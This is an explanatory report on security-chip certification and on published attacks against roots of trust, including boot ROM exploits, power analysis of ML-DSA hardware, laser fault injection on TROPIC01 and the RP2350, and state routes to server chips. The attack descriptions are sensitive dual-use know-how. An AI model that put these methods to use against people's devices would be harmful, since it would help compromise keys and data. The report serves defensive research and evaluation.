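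Apple announced in 2025 that macOS 26 would be the last version for Intel Macs. That version supports only five of the sixteen T2 models, counting the two forms of the Mac Pro separately. The others depend on security updates for older versions.

### A new boot ROM exploit in 2026

In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift released usbliter8, an exploit for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13, the two chips in which Apple had fixed the checkm8 flaw. The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026) reports that the exploit takes under two seconds. The attacker must have the device in DFU mode and connect it to a small microcontroller board. In 2019, Trail of Bits had urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy phones with an A12 or later chip, and some of those phones are now known to have an unpatchable flaw too.

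The new flaw concerns a circuit that restricts which parts of memory other components can reach. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips* reports that the A14 and later chips appear to configure this circuit correctly, so the same attack does not work on them. The M1 is from the same generation as the A14, which suggests Macs with Apple's own processors are safe from this exploit.

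usbliter8 does not directly break the Secure Enclave, so the passcode protections that Apple added in the A12 should still hold. The T2's enclave also held for the first ten months after checkm8, until Pangu presented blackbird. Forensic companies have a strong reason to look for a similar flaw in the A12 and A13. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), published within a month of the new exploit, describes such exploits as an important part of extracting data from phones.

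## Why did certification miss these flaws?

Common Criteria laboratories had evaluated the flawed chips from NXP, STMicroelectronics and Infineon before outsiders broke them. Manufacturers gave the laboratories source code and specially prepared chips, while the researchers who found the flaws had to work from timings, emissions and public keys.

### What an evaluation covers

The manufacturer first writes a security target, which specifies the parts of the product to be evaluated and lists the security claims for them. For common products such as TPMs and smart-card chips, the target usually follows a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for that type of product. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which checks the design documents, tests the functions and tries to break the product. The laboratory then reports to a national certification body, such as Germany's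 BSI, which decides whether to issue a certificate.

In *Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, Patel (2026), a former evaluator, explains that a certificate covers only one version of a product in one configuration, and only what falls inside the boundary that the manufacturer drew. The certification body publishes the security target and a summary, but not the laboratory's full report.

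Certificates carry two grades that are easy to confuse. The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from 1 to 7 and describes how thorough the whole evaluation was, including checks on documents and the manufacturer's development process. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the manufacturer added requirements from outside that level. Resistance to attack has its own grade, AVA_VAN, which runs from 1 to 5. At level 4 a product must withstand attackers with "moderate" potential, and at level 5 those with "high" potential.

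*Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out how to test for these flaws. Testing a new chip for AVA_VAN 5 should take about three person-months, once the laboratory has worked out on paper where the chip might be vulnerable. In that time the laboratory has to consider probing, glitching, side channels and software attacks. To save time, it can ask for open samples, which are chips that run the laboratory's own test programs or have some protections switched off. It can also ask for chips whose keys it knows.

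FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic products, has four levels. Accredited laboratories check, among other things, that each algorithm produces correct results. Some of the devices that Moghimi and colleagues found vulnerable had been validated at level 2 of FIPS 140-2, the version then in force. A chip can pass a test of its results while its response times reveal the key. Infineon's faulty library would also pass a test for primes, because the numbers it generated were prime.

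### How laboratories score an attack

A chip can pass certification despite a working attack if the evaluator decides the attack is hard enough. Under the rules, the evaluator assigns points for the effort of finding the attack and for the effort of repeating it on another chip. The second score is based on a different person repeating the attack from written instructions by the person who found it. Roche and colleagues used an earlier version of these rules to score their own attack on the Titan Security Key.

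| Factor | What the Titan attack needed | Points for finding it | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over four months to find, under a day to repeat | 6 | 3 |
| Expertise | Expertise in several fields to find, one expert to repeat | 7 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
| Number of chips | Fewer than ten | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Electromagnetic measuring equipment and custom software | 3 | 4 |
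| Open samples | None | 0 | Not allowed |
| Total | | 16 | 11 |

An attack gets up to 6 points for the time it takes to find and up to 10 for the time it takes to repeat, so a chip scores better if the attack is still slow to repeat. Expertise ranges from a layman, which adds no points, to specialists in several separate fields. A "proficient" attacker can follow an established procedure, while an expert can devise or adapt one.

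An attack scores no points for knowledge of the design if the information is public, and up to 9 if only a few people at the manufacturer can see it. The number of chips the attack needs also counts, because some attacks destroy chips or work on only a few of them. Equipment is "standard" if each item costs up to €10,000, "specialised" up to €200,000 and "bespoke" above that, though the rules also classify many tools by name. An attack that needs open samples scores up to 9 points, depending on how closely the manufacturer guards them.

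The two totals are then added:

| Total points | The chip resists attackers with |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic potential |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic potential |
| 25–30 | Moderate potential |
| 31 or more | High potential |

The Titan attack's 27 points mean that the chip resists an attacker with moderate potential but not one with high potential, which would be enough for AVA_VAN 4 but not for AVA_VAN 5. The result had no formal consequence, because the certificates for this generation of NXP chips and their cryptographic libraries had already lapsed.

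The score depends heavily on judgement. ENISA now treats giving six points for an attack that takes more than four months as an exception that needs justification, and it reserves the "several fields" expertise rating for very specific cases. If the certification body had given 5 points for time and 5 for a single expert, the total would have been 24, too low even for AVA_VAN 4. The manufacturer can dispute a laboratory's score before certification, and if they cannot agree, the certification body decides.

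Adding the two totals also obscures how much easier an attack becomes once someone has published it. ENISA separates finding an attack from repeating it because card issuers need to know how much effort each takes. Repeating the Titan attack from good instructions scores only the 11 points in the last column. For new types of attack, the certification body can also set a date after which the effort of developing the method no longer earns points, so a chip's score can fall even if the chip hasn't changed.

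### The certificates of the broken chips

| Flaw | Certification of the affected products |
|---|---|
| TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics chip | EAL4+, under a protection profile that requires resistance to timing attacks |
| ROCA, Infineon chips | Some at EAL5+ and some under FIPS 140-2, from 2012 at the latest |
| EUCLEAK, Infineon chips | AVA_VAN 4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN 5 for the others, from 2010 to 2024 |

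The entry for ROCA comes from CERT-EU. For EUCLEAK, Roche went through the public certificates and counted about 80 evaluations of chips with the vulnerable code. His figures for the four chip families add up to 77 certifications and 27 smaller updates to existing certificates.

### Secret code and known attacks

Manufacturers keep the code of secure elements secret, and Roche and colleagues write that the industry still considers secrecy an extra layer of security. The laboratories can read the code, so secrecy doesn't explain what they missed, but it does keep the code from other people who might notice a mistake. Roche needed long experiments to establish that Infineon's mask was 32 bits long, which anyone with the source code could have looked up.

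The scoring rules also give manufacturers a reason to keep designs secret, since an attack that requires confidential information earns more points. The researchers used no inside information in the Titan attack, so NXP's secrecy earned no points of this kind, but it probably added to the time and expertise they needed.

A second explanation is that laboratories test only for attacks they already know. ENISA's rules list attack types that every evaluation must consider. The list is a minimum, and ENISA encourages laboratories to look for new attacks, but three person-months leave little time for research. Roche and colleagues spent longer than that on a single weakness.

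This explanation fits some of the flaws better than others, and it does not fit TPM-Fail at all. Timing attacks had been publicly known since 1996, the protection profile listed them, and testing for them requires only software and a clock. The laboratory may have skipped the test, or run it and misjudged the result, but outsiders cannot tell which without the full report.

ROCA is a better example of a flaw that the attack catalogue didn't cover. The catalogue has nine headings, from physical probing to software attacks, and none of them is about mathematical structure in generated keys. The closest covers attacks on random number generators, but the generator in Infineon's chips worked properly.

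Before EUCLEAK, Roche knew of no side-channel attack on this form of the Euclidean algorithm, and he quotes a 2020 paper that described the algorithm as safe. An evaluator could have seen the varying running time and the short mask in Infineon's code and judged the combination acceptable. But laboratories had known for years that the running time of a secret computation should not vary, and this variation first caught Roche's attention.

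### Evaluations that rely on earlier ones

Many smart cards combine one company's chip with another company's software. One laboratory evaluates the chip, and the laboratory that later evaluates the finished card relies on the result. Under ENISA's rules, the second laboratory may run test programs on the chip but may not use them to repeat the first evaluation. This avoids paying twice for work that can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, but a mistake in the first evaluation can carry over to every product built on the chip.

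Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, traced these links by searching the public documents of 5,394 certified products for references to other certificates. The product that most others relied on was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which 77 certified products depended on directly or through another product. Not all were necessarily vulnerable, since a card that never generates RSA keys on the chip does not use the faulty function.

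Reliance on earlier work also makes the 80 evaluations of Infineon's inversion code weaker evidence of scrutiny. Roche's 77 certifications cover only 19 chip models, and one of these, the M7892 B11, received five certificates between 2012 and 2020. Laboratories can reuse parts of an earlier evaluation for a new version or a related product, and the public documents don't show how often anyone examined the inversion code afresh. Laboratories did have regular opportunities to do so, because the German and Dutch certification bodies require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in such a chain every 18 months.

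### The boundary and the laboratory's customer

The laboratories missed ROCA even though the evidence suggests that RSA key generation was inside the boundary of the evaluation. Janovsky and colleagues identify the faulty version of the RSA library as part of the certified chip with the widest reach, and a certificate for another Infineon chip (BSI, 2017) lists an RSA library as an optional part of the product. The library was therefore inside the boundary for at least these chips, although Patel describes it as a common problem that manufacturers can obtain certificates that leave out functions their customers depend on. Only the laboratories' unpublished reports could show how closely they examined the library's method of choosing primes.

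Patel recounts that some economists blame the way laboratories are paid. A manufacturer that can choose its laboratory has a reason to prefer an undemanding one, and buyers cannot easily tell the difference. Patel also mentions a certified PIN-entry device for cards that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. A mistake that basic is hard to blame on a lack of time or on new attack methods. The incentive is real, but it does not show that any laboratory was lenient with Infineon or STMicroelectronics.

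### The case for certified chips

The public record includes only the flaws that evaluation laboratories missed. When a laboratory finds a flaw, the manufacturer can correct it before the product goes on sale, and confidentiality rules keep the finding private, so nobody outside the certification scheme can calculate what share of flaws the laboratories catch.

Physical attacks on certified chips do seem to take more money and time. The Titan attack needed costlier equipment and more time with each device than the voltage glitch on AMD's security processor. ENISA lists glitching equipment as standard and includes fault injection in its catalogue, so a laboratory would normally consider glitching attacks on any secure element. In TPM-Fail, the certified STMicroelectronics chip was harder to break than Intel's firmware TPM, though its smaller timing differences may have nothing to do with certification.

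ROCA is the main exception, since the certified chips generated weaker keys than ordinary free software did.

The small number of public breaks is limited evidence that certification works, because few people have the equipment and patience to look for such flaws. A single flaw can also affect dozens of certified products, so counting published attacks understates how many certificates were wrong.

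### What certifiers had changed by 2026

Infineon and BSI responded to both flaws by having corrected software evaluated. After ROCA, Infineon said the new key-generation function had passed evaluation and was going through certification (eeNews Europe, *Infineon responds to encryption chip vulnerability*, 2017). After EUCLEAK, BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon TPMs. BSI told heise online that it was still analysing other products that used Infineon's chips and libraries. It leaves manufacturers to tell their customers about updates.

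Moghimi and colleagues called for an evaluation process that keeps evolving as new attacks appear. But each certificate still applies to a specific version of a product, which can slow repairs. Janovsky and colleagues point out that any significant update to a certified product requires another formal evaluation. Until that evaluation is finished, a manufacturer may have to choose between selling the certified version and the corrected one.

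The EU has since created a Common Criteria scheme through a 2024 regulation. Only national authorities may issue certificates at its "high" assurance level, and BSI (2026) has issued one under the new rules. BSI already issued the certificates in Germany under the old system, so the regulation changes less there than it might seem to. According to BSI, manufacturers, vendors or distributors still apply for certification.

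The revised scoring rules took effect on 16 December 2025, according to ENISA's web page *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), which lists the versions in force. The rules' revision history lists clearer restrictions on the most secret design information and a reference to new rules for composite products, but no change to the point thresholds or the recommended testing time.

New protection profiles for security chips followed in March 2026. *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026), an announcement by the industry association Eurosmart, describes optional modules for loading data securely, controlling access to memory and limiting the use of test features. Secure loading could make it easier to correct chips already in use, if manufacturers use it for updates. Thales sponsored the profiles with Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, the three companies whose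 certified chips researchers had broken.

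## Do newer root-of-trust chips withstand the same attacks?

Newer chips have more defences than the chips in the five cases, but researchers have still got past several of those defences. In 2026, a laboratory used lasers to take over TROPIC01, a secure element, and to open the locked debug port of the RP2350, a microcontroller with security features. The evidence on Caliptra and OpenTitan, two open designs meant for servers, is more mixed. All four chips rely on a few general defences, each with drawbacks and known limits.

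### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking means splitting a secret into random pieces, called shares, and computing on each piece separately. A secret bit x becomes a random bit x₀ and a second bit x₁ = x ⊕ x₀, where ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever x is, so measuring one share reveals nothing about x. The chip generates new shares for every computation.

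Some operations are easy to mask. To compute a ⊕ b, the chip combines the first share of a with the first share of b, then does the same with the second shares. The operation AND, written ∧, is harder because every share of a has to meet every share of b. If the chip simply joined the two products that contain a₀, it would get

(a₀ ∧ b₀) ⊕ (a₀ ∧ b₁) = a₀ ∧ b

which depends on the secret bit b. It therefore adds a fresh random bit R between them:

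x₀ = (a₀ ∧ b₀) ⊕ R ⊕ (a₀ ∧ b₁)
x₁ = (a₁ ∧ b₀) ⊕ R ⊕ (a₁ ∧ b₁)

R cancels out when x₀ and x₁ are combined. Saarinen (2025) points out in *Why "Adams Bridge" Leaks* that the chip has to add R before the second product. An attacker can defeat two shares by combining measurements of both, so some designs use more shares. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, while the resources needed for an AND grow with the square of that number.

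Blinding, which Roche and colleagues proposed for the Titan Security Key, serves the same purpose for elliptic curves and takes much less computation. EUCLEAK worked because Infineon's mask was too short.

### Random delays

Random delays, like the pauses in NXP's code, misalign an attacker's measurements. They slow the chip, and an attacker can overcome them by taking more measurements. Averaging n measurements reduces random noise by a factor of √n, so if delays make the signal ten times fainter, the attacker needs about a hundred times as many. Random delays would also have blurred the response times in TPM-Fail, much as network noise did in the attack on a VPN server, which needed 35 times as many signatures.

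An attacker who can recognise the delays can remove them. The ESP32-C5, a microcontroller from the Chinese company Espressif, hides its real encryption steps among dummy ones. Espressif's *Security Advisory Concerning Bypassing Pseudo-Round Mechanism of XTS-AES Using CPA Attack* (2026) reports that a researcher got around this because the chip's power use was recognisably different during dummy and real steps.

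### Making one fault insufficient

A program can check a signature twice, so that an attacker needs two faults instead of one. This adds only a few instructions if the program repeats just the final comparison. On AMD's Zen 3 server CPU, the voltage glitch worked in 0.129% of attempts. If a second check had required an independent and equally difficult fault, the attack would have worked about once in 600,000 attempts and taken three weeks instead of 41 minutes. The gain is smaller if one disturbance can disrupt both checks.

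A patient attacker can still break a newer version of a chip that takes two faults instead of one. In *Defeating a secure element with multiple laser fault injections*, Hériveaux (2021) used two laser faults to extract secrets from a Microchip secure element whose predecessor had required only one. Microchip added more countermeasures, and *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) then presented three new vulnerabilities in other commands. All the versions used the same silicon, and Microchip had changed only the code in the ROM.

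Designers can also store important values so that a single flipped bit does not change their meaning. The RP2350 keeps eight copies of each critical security flag and treats the flag as set if at least three copies are set. An attacker has to change six copies to switch off a protection. This takes eight times the storage, and it doesn't help if a fault makes the processor skip the instruction that reads the flag.

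Saarinen found a weakness in a similar precaution in Caliptra. Its signature hardware returns 64 bytes instead of a pass/fail result, and the firmware accepts the signature if those bytes match the signature's first 64. But when the hardware rejects a malformed signature early, it returns 64 zeros, so a forged signature that began with 64 zeros would have passed for any message and any key.

The developers had already added a firmware check for such signatures in March 2025, and in May they told Saarinen that they would mention the problem in the hardware documentation. This check is an ordinary yes-or-no decision, so an attacker might be able to glitch it. Saarinen could not test this because the firmware was unfinished.

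Sensors are the other common defence against faults. A voltage sensor can reset the chip when the supply drops, which might have stopped the attack on AMD's processor, and a light sensor can reset it when a laser hits the chip. Sensors take up space on the chip, and they can interrupt normal use if they are too sensitive.

### Keys that later firmware never sees

A chip can also limit what an attacker gains from a successful break-in. In Caliptra, each chip has a unique secret, which it stores in encrypted form in its fuses. At power-up, hardware decrypts the secret, derives the first key material from it and erases it. Even the boot ROM can only use the resulting keys, not read them. The chip then derives a new secret for each stage of firmware:

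C₁ = F(C₀, hash of the first stage, security settings)
C₂ = F(C₁, hash of the second stage)

The first stage receives C₁, uses F to compute C₂, and passes only C₂ to the second stage. Because F is a one-way function, malicious code in the second stage cannot recover C₁ from C₂, and changing the code changes its hash and therefore its keys. AMD's design used the firmware's version number instead of its hash, which let Buhren and Krachenfels obtain keys for every version by writing a false number. Caliptra's scheme still depends on the boot ROM computing the first hash correctly.

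Someone at the factory might copy the chip's original secret before the owner receives it. CHIPS Alliance therefore designed Caliptra to let owners add random values to the fuses when the chip arrives. The chip mixes these values into a new identity key, which the owner registers and uses to check the chip from then on. A thief who has only the factory secret cannot compute the new key. However, the owner has to register the key over a connection the thief cannot tamper with, and the protection fails if someone later reads the fuses, such as during a repair.

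None of these defences would have prevented ROCA, because Infineon's chips generated weak keys even when working as designed. They also would not have removed the programming mistake in the T2's boot ROM, although better key separation could have reduced the damage.

### The attackers Caliptra is meant to resist

CHIPS Alliance assumes that some attackers are experts who can measure a chip's power use and emissions, or disturb it by changing its voltage, clock or temperature or by applying electromagnetic pulses. For the most valuable secrets, it also assumes that the attacker controls all the changeable firmware on the chip, including Caliptra's own. It excludes attacks that involve opening the chip's package, which include most laser attacks.

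The Caliptra specification makes countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis only a "strong recommendation". It leaves physical design and certification to each chipmaker. For several glitching threats, the protection it lists is environmental monitoring with sensors. Two chips with identical Caliptra logic could therefore differ in how well they resist glitching, so each would need its own test.

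### Power analysis of Caliptra's new signatures

A large quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, so NIST standardised a replacement called ML-DSA in 2024. Caliptra runs ML-DSA on a dedicated circuit named Adams Bridge. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh attacked an early version of this circuit in *Efficient CPA Attack on Hardware Implementation of ML-DSA*. They loaded it onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic users can configure, and recorded its power use with an oscilloscope while it generated 10,000 signatures.

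To make a signature, the circuit multiplies part of the private key, s₁, by a number called the challenge, c, and adds a fresh random value y:

z = y + c·s₁

Strictly, these are lists of numbers, which the circuit first transforms so that it can multiply them entry by entry. The signature contains z and enough information for anyone to compute c. Each entry of the transformed key has 8,380,417 possible values. For each value, the researchers calculated the product the circuit would get with each known challenge, and how many bits would change when it stored that product. Changing more bits uses more power. The right value is the one whose predicted bit changes best match the recorded power use over all the signatures.

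Caliptra made this easier by clearing the circuit's registers before each signature, a security feature that leaves no old secrets behind. The researchers therefore knew that the first product would replace zeros, and they did not also have to guess the registers' previous contents.

The experiment recovered only some of the 1,792 entries in the attacked part of the key, although according to the abstract an attacker can extract Caliptra's "secret keys". The circuit processes the other entries in much the same way, so a full recovery seems plausible. In the results, the reported 99.99% success rate is the statistical confidence in the match, not the share of keys recovered.

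In the scenario that Karabulut and Azarderakhsh propose, an attacker loads many different firmware images and measures the chip as it signs a certificate for each. An attacker who recovered a signing key from these measurements could forge certificates about what the chip is running. But Caliptra signs each certificate with both ML-DSA and ECDSA, so a verifier that checks both signatures would reject a forgery made with only one of the keys.

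### Partial masking and the dispute over it

The attacked version had no masking and was not documented as resistant to side-channel attacks. The version released in May 2025 masked the multiplication that the attack had used. *Adam's Bridge Side-Channel Protection*, by Bisheh-Niasar and Emre Karabulut (not Merve Karabulut, who carried out the attack), describes the design that Microsoft's engineers chose. The circuit masks the multiplication and the first stage of the inverse transform that follows. In the later stages, it only shuffles the order of operations.

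Even this partial masking increased the circuit's area sixfold and made signing 37% slower. Multiplying a share by a public number is easy, but reducing the result modulo 8,380,417 requires a larger, slower circuit because the original method, cutting the product into groups of bits, does not work on each share separately. *Drop-In Masked Modular Reduction for ML-DSA* (Karabulut and Azarderakhsh, 2026), a later paper by the researchers behind the attack, proposes another circuit for this step and reports that it needs 86.7% fewer of an FPGA's basic logic cells than Caliptra's version and runs 12 times as fast.

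Microsoft's engineers tested the protected circuit by comparing its power use for one fixed input with its power use for random inputs. A test score, t, above 4.5 or below −4.5 indicates a leak. Bisheh-Niasar, Karabulut and colleagues (2026) report in *Adams Bridge Accelerator* that the test found no leak in "critical datapaths" with up to a million traces. In October 2025, CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced a Caliptra release with the protected circuit.

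Saarinen tested the whole signing operation instead, using a simulation that counted how many bits changed in each clock cycle. He found the strongest leak near the start, where the circuit unpacks the private key without masking it, and smaller leaks inside the masked parts. In *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) also used a simulation and detected a leak around the first stage of the inverse transform.

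| Test | What it examined | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karabulut and Azarderakhsh | Unprotected circuit on an FPGA | 10,000 | Recovered parts of the key |
| Saarinen | Signing in the May 2025 version, simulated | 11,000 | Leaks with t up to 185.5 |
| Bisheh-Niasar and Karabulut | Multiplication and inverse transform on an FPGA | 1,000,000 | t stayed within 4.5 |
| Iskander and Kirah | First round of the inverse transform, simulated | 10,000 per group | Leak with t of 13.18 |

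These results are compatible. The simulations have no electrical noise, so they show leaks that an oscilloscope might never pick up. Saarinen recovered no key and thinks the circuit may be safe in practice because it processes so many bits at once. Iskander and Kirah also recovered no key, and their measurement covered an unmasked stage as well as the masked one. The current version of their paper withdraws an earlier claim that this part passed the test, along with several other claims.

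Their observation about shuffling is easier to check because it comes from the published design. The circuit picks its order of operations using six random bits, so it has only 64 possible orders per layer, while a full shuffle of 64 operations would have about 2^296. Microsoft's engineers argue that the unmasked stages are safe mainly because an attacker would have to guess two 23-bit numbers at once, which gives 2^46 combinations. Attacks that combine information from many operations don't have to guess this way, though nobody has published one against hardware with these countermeasures enabled.

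A mathematical proof that the masking is secure would be stronger evidence than any of these measurements, but the designers "do not claim formal provability". In *Structural Dependency Analysis for Masked NTT Hardware*, Iskander and Kirah (2026) tried to provide part of such a proof. They found 363 wires in one component where the two shares might meet, proved that 198 were safe against an attacker who observes one wire at a time, and left the other 165 for the designers to examine.

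### OpenTitan in the laboratory

OpenTitan is another open root of trust, managed by the British non-profit company lowRISC. The first chips, made by Nuvoton, are in Chromebooks, and Google is introducing them in its data centres. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* covers manufactured chips (both engineering samples and the production version), unlike the tests of Caliptra's signature circuit.

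Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, measured side channels and injected faults with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. It also photographed the faint light that working transistors give off to locate the chip's sensitive parts. The tests covered the main processor, the memory, the cryptographic circuits and the accelerator for large numbers. The institute assumed a very capable attacker with physical access, and opened the chips by etching and milling them.

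The published account mentions "key security vulnerabilities" in its introduction but doesn't name any, and it gives no success rates or numbers of measurements. It concludes that OpenTitan has a robust security model, but doesn't include enough detail for readers to check this. The laboratory's site has a Common Criteria certificate at EAL7, the highest level, but the certificate doesn't cover the chip.

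Google and lowRISC took part in the evaluation, and lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests. Their help probably let the laboratory examine more of the chip in the time it had, but both organisations have a stake in OpenTitan. The partners have published their test programs, so another laboratory could repeat the work and report the numbers.

lowRISC's *A side-channel hardened hardware accelerated implementation of ML-DSA in OpenTitan* describes ML-DSA software for future versions of the chip. The software relies on a masking circuit that lowRISC has formally verified. It protects the complete algorithm against attackers who use one measurement point at a time, whereas Caliptra masks only selected steps.

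### A laser against TROPIC01

A laser can disturb just a few transistors, whereas a voltage drop disturbs the whole chip. Silicon is nearly transparent to some infrared light, so attackers usually remove the package from the back of the chip and shine the laser through the silicon. The light briefly makes transistors conduct when they should not, which can change a bit or disrupt an instruction.

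The Donjon is the security laboratory of Ledger, a French maker of cryptocurrency wallets. Its paper *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* describes an attack on a chip from the Czech company Tropic Square. Trezor, a rival wallet maker, uses the chip in its Safe 7. Tropic Square publishes the chip's circuit design and most of its code, but not the laser detectors or the main processor's boot ROM.

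The researchers used the published code to choose where to inject a fault. To resist faults, TROPIC01 verifies each signature it makes with two identical comparisons, but it checks the signature on new firmware with only one. The code records success as a long, distinctive value that a random fault is unlikely to produce. However, the instructions that write this value come directly after those for failure, so a fault that skips a single jump would be enough to reach them.

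The researchers first switched off the laser detectors on special samples from Tropic Square. They fired the laser at different places on the chip while it checked valid signatures, and mapped the checking circuit by noting where the check failed but the chip kept running. They then sent an invalid signature and targeted the end of the check until the chip accepted it. With the detectors back on, attacks at some of the same positions still worked without raising an alarm.

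The attack needs one fault to install false firmware and another to start it, because the chip checks the signature again at every boot. The two faults together took about an hour on average. The first success came five weeks after the project began. The false firmware stays in the chip's memory but will not run at the next boot unless the attacker fires the laser again, so the attack is better suited to extracting secrets than to planting lasting malware.

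### The stored secrets

At first, some of the chip's secrets seemed safe because a mechanism called MAC-and-Destroy protected them. It releases a secret only for the correct input, such as one derived from the user's PIN, and limits the number of attempts. No firmware appeared able to reach it, and Ledger Donjon spent a month trying to break it without success.

Tropic Square then looked for a way to bypass MAC-and-Destroy and found one. When Ledger's researchers heard that a bypass existed, they resumed their work and found vulnerabilities that also defeated the mechanism. Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026) adds that false firmware can read elliptic-curve keys and other user data without defeating MAC-and-Destroy, because only the firmware protects them. The company is withholding the details of the MAC-and-Destroy flaw until spring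 2027.

Every TROPIC01 sold by the time of the announcement in June 2026 has these flaws. Tropic Square advised customers to disable the mode in which the chip accepts new firmware. Ledger Donjon tested this on five samples and got around it by using the laser to make a check on valid firmware fail. The chip then returned to that mode by itself. This extra fault worked almost 90% of the time, and the whole attack still took less than an hour.

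Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) puts the equipment cost above €30,000 and rates the flaw as medium severity. The company planned to deliver corrected chips by the end of 2026. Publishing the code probably helped the attackers find the single comparison sooner, but keeping the detectors secret didn't stop them. Tropic Square also publicly disclosed a flaw its own engineers had found, whereas Infineon made no public statement about EUCLEAK.

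### A laser against the RP2350

The RP2350 from Raspberry Pi is a general-purpose microcontroller, not a secure element or a dedicated root of trust, but it has secure boot, glitch detectors and a permanent setting that disables its debug port. Raspberry Pi invited researchers to attack the chip in 2024 and fixed several of the flaws they found.

Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (September 2026) covers the corrected version. The researchers set up their own chip as in Raspberry Pi's challenge, with debugging disabled and the glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The detectors, which detect timing errors caused by a disturbed clock or supply voltage, did not prevent the laser attack.

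The setting that disables debugging has the eight-copy protection. But the chip also has a register that lets trusted software turn debugging back on, and setting two of its bits gives a debugger access to protected memory. If the researchers could set those two bits, they didn't need to change the eight copies.

The researchers found the register by comparing images of the light from the chip's transistors. They then fired the laser around that spot and used the debug connection to see which pulses had an effect. Pulses at two nearby positions set the two bits.

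The researchers then read a secret from the chip's permanent memory. Firmware normally locks this secret soon after the chip starts, but they used a special reset that stopped the chip before the firmware ran. The permanent lock still allowed trusted software to read the secret, and the debugger now had the same access.

Ledger Donjon estimates that the equipment cost about $250,000. Much of the work went into finding the register, which should be in the same place on every chip of that version. Someone repeating the attack could probably skip the search and manage with less equipment, but would still have to get hold of each target chip and open its package.

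## What would each break give a state that targets a server?

An intelligence service can afford any of the equipment described so far, including the $250,000 laser setup that Ledger Donjon used on the RP2350. The harder problem is getting the right chip, or another chip whose keys work just as well, without the operator noticing.

### Ways to reach a chip

A state can intercept a server before its owner receives it. A 2010 internal newsletter of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Glenn Greenwald published in *No Place to Hide* (2014), describes staff opening shipments of servers and routers, installing implants and sending the equipment on to its buyers. An interceptor could also copy a key and leave the machine unaltered. The secret in an AMD CPU's fuses is meant to last as long as the chip, so a copy made in transit could still be useful years later.

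After a server is delivered, a state usually needs someone inside. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reprints a list of attack routes from a 2024 study by the US research institute RAND. They include bribery, extortion, getting an agent hired, planting small devices, and even armed break-in and military takeover. Maintenance gives an insider an ordinary reason to open a server or carry parts away. A discarded CPU or TPM may still contain its endorsement key, and verifiers will accept that key until someone configures them to reject it.

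Buying the same model is easier and attracts no attention. Roche and his colleagues practised on smart cards with chips similar to those in their targets. A state can destroy as many copies as it needs while it looks for a flaw.

A state could also steal keys from the manufacturer, without attacking any chip. According to The Intercept (2015), the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, broke into the internal networks of Gemalto, the largest maker of SIM cards, and stole keys in bulk. Infineon apparently generated the endorsement keys of some TPMs outside the chip, so copies may have existed, at least briefly, on factory computers.

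### What leaked papers show about state laboratories

The clearest public evidence of state work on security chips comes from documents that Edward Snowden took from the NSA. The Intercept used them to describe the Trusted Computing Base Jamboree, a secret annual conference that the CIA had sponsored since 2006. Researchers from the US government-funded Sandia National Laboratories presented some of the work. According to an NSA wiki page from 2012, the conference was meant to help "developers trying to circumvent or exploit new security capabilities".

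The Intercept's *TPM Vulnerabilities to Power Analysis and An Exposed Exploit to Bitlocker* (2015) is the abstract of a talk from March 2010, more than nine years before TPM-Fail. The presenters had used publicly known power-analysis attacks on the RSA code in TPMs from five manufacturers. They promised results on extracting a key from a TPM's electromagnetic emissions while the chip was still on its motherboard. They also announced an unpublished attack that could get private-key information from a single trace. It targeted a common RSA shortcut in which the chip computes separately with each of the two secret primes.

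The presenters had also worked out how someone with the right private key can change which register values a TPM requires before it releases a secret. In their example, they altered BitLocker's data so that software no longer detected changes to the computer's boot firmware.

This is good evidence that a state-funded laboratory could extract keys from some TPMs by 2010. But the abstract does not specify which models, how many measurements the attacks took, or whether anyone had used them against a real target.

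Two abstracts on the American Civil Liberties Union's website claim much less. They concern Apple's A4, the processor in the iPhone 4, which contained a key that protected the boot firmware and was believed to be the same in every Apple mobile device of the time. *Differential Power Analysis on the Apple A4 Processor* describes measurements of the chip's emissions during encryption. Its presenters offered to discuss their progress and explained what the key would be useful for "if successful". *Secure key extraction by physical de-processing of Apple's A4 processor* describes a plan to take the chip apart. Its presenters were still trying to find out where the chip stored the key and in what kind of memory.

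Neither abstract shows that anyone got the key. The 2012 programme listed a talk on the next processor, the A5, but gave a CIA official's contact details instead of an abstract. The Intercept acknowledges that the documents do not show how successful the work on Apple's encryption was, and Schneier (2015), in *Can the NSA Break Microsoft's BitLocker?*, found "not a lot of hard information" in them.

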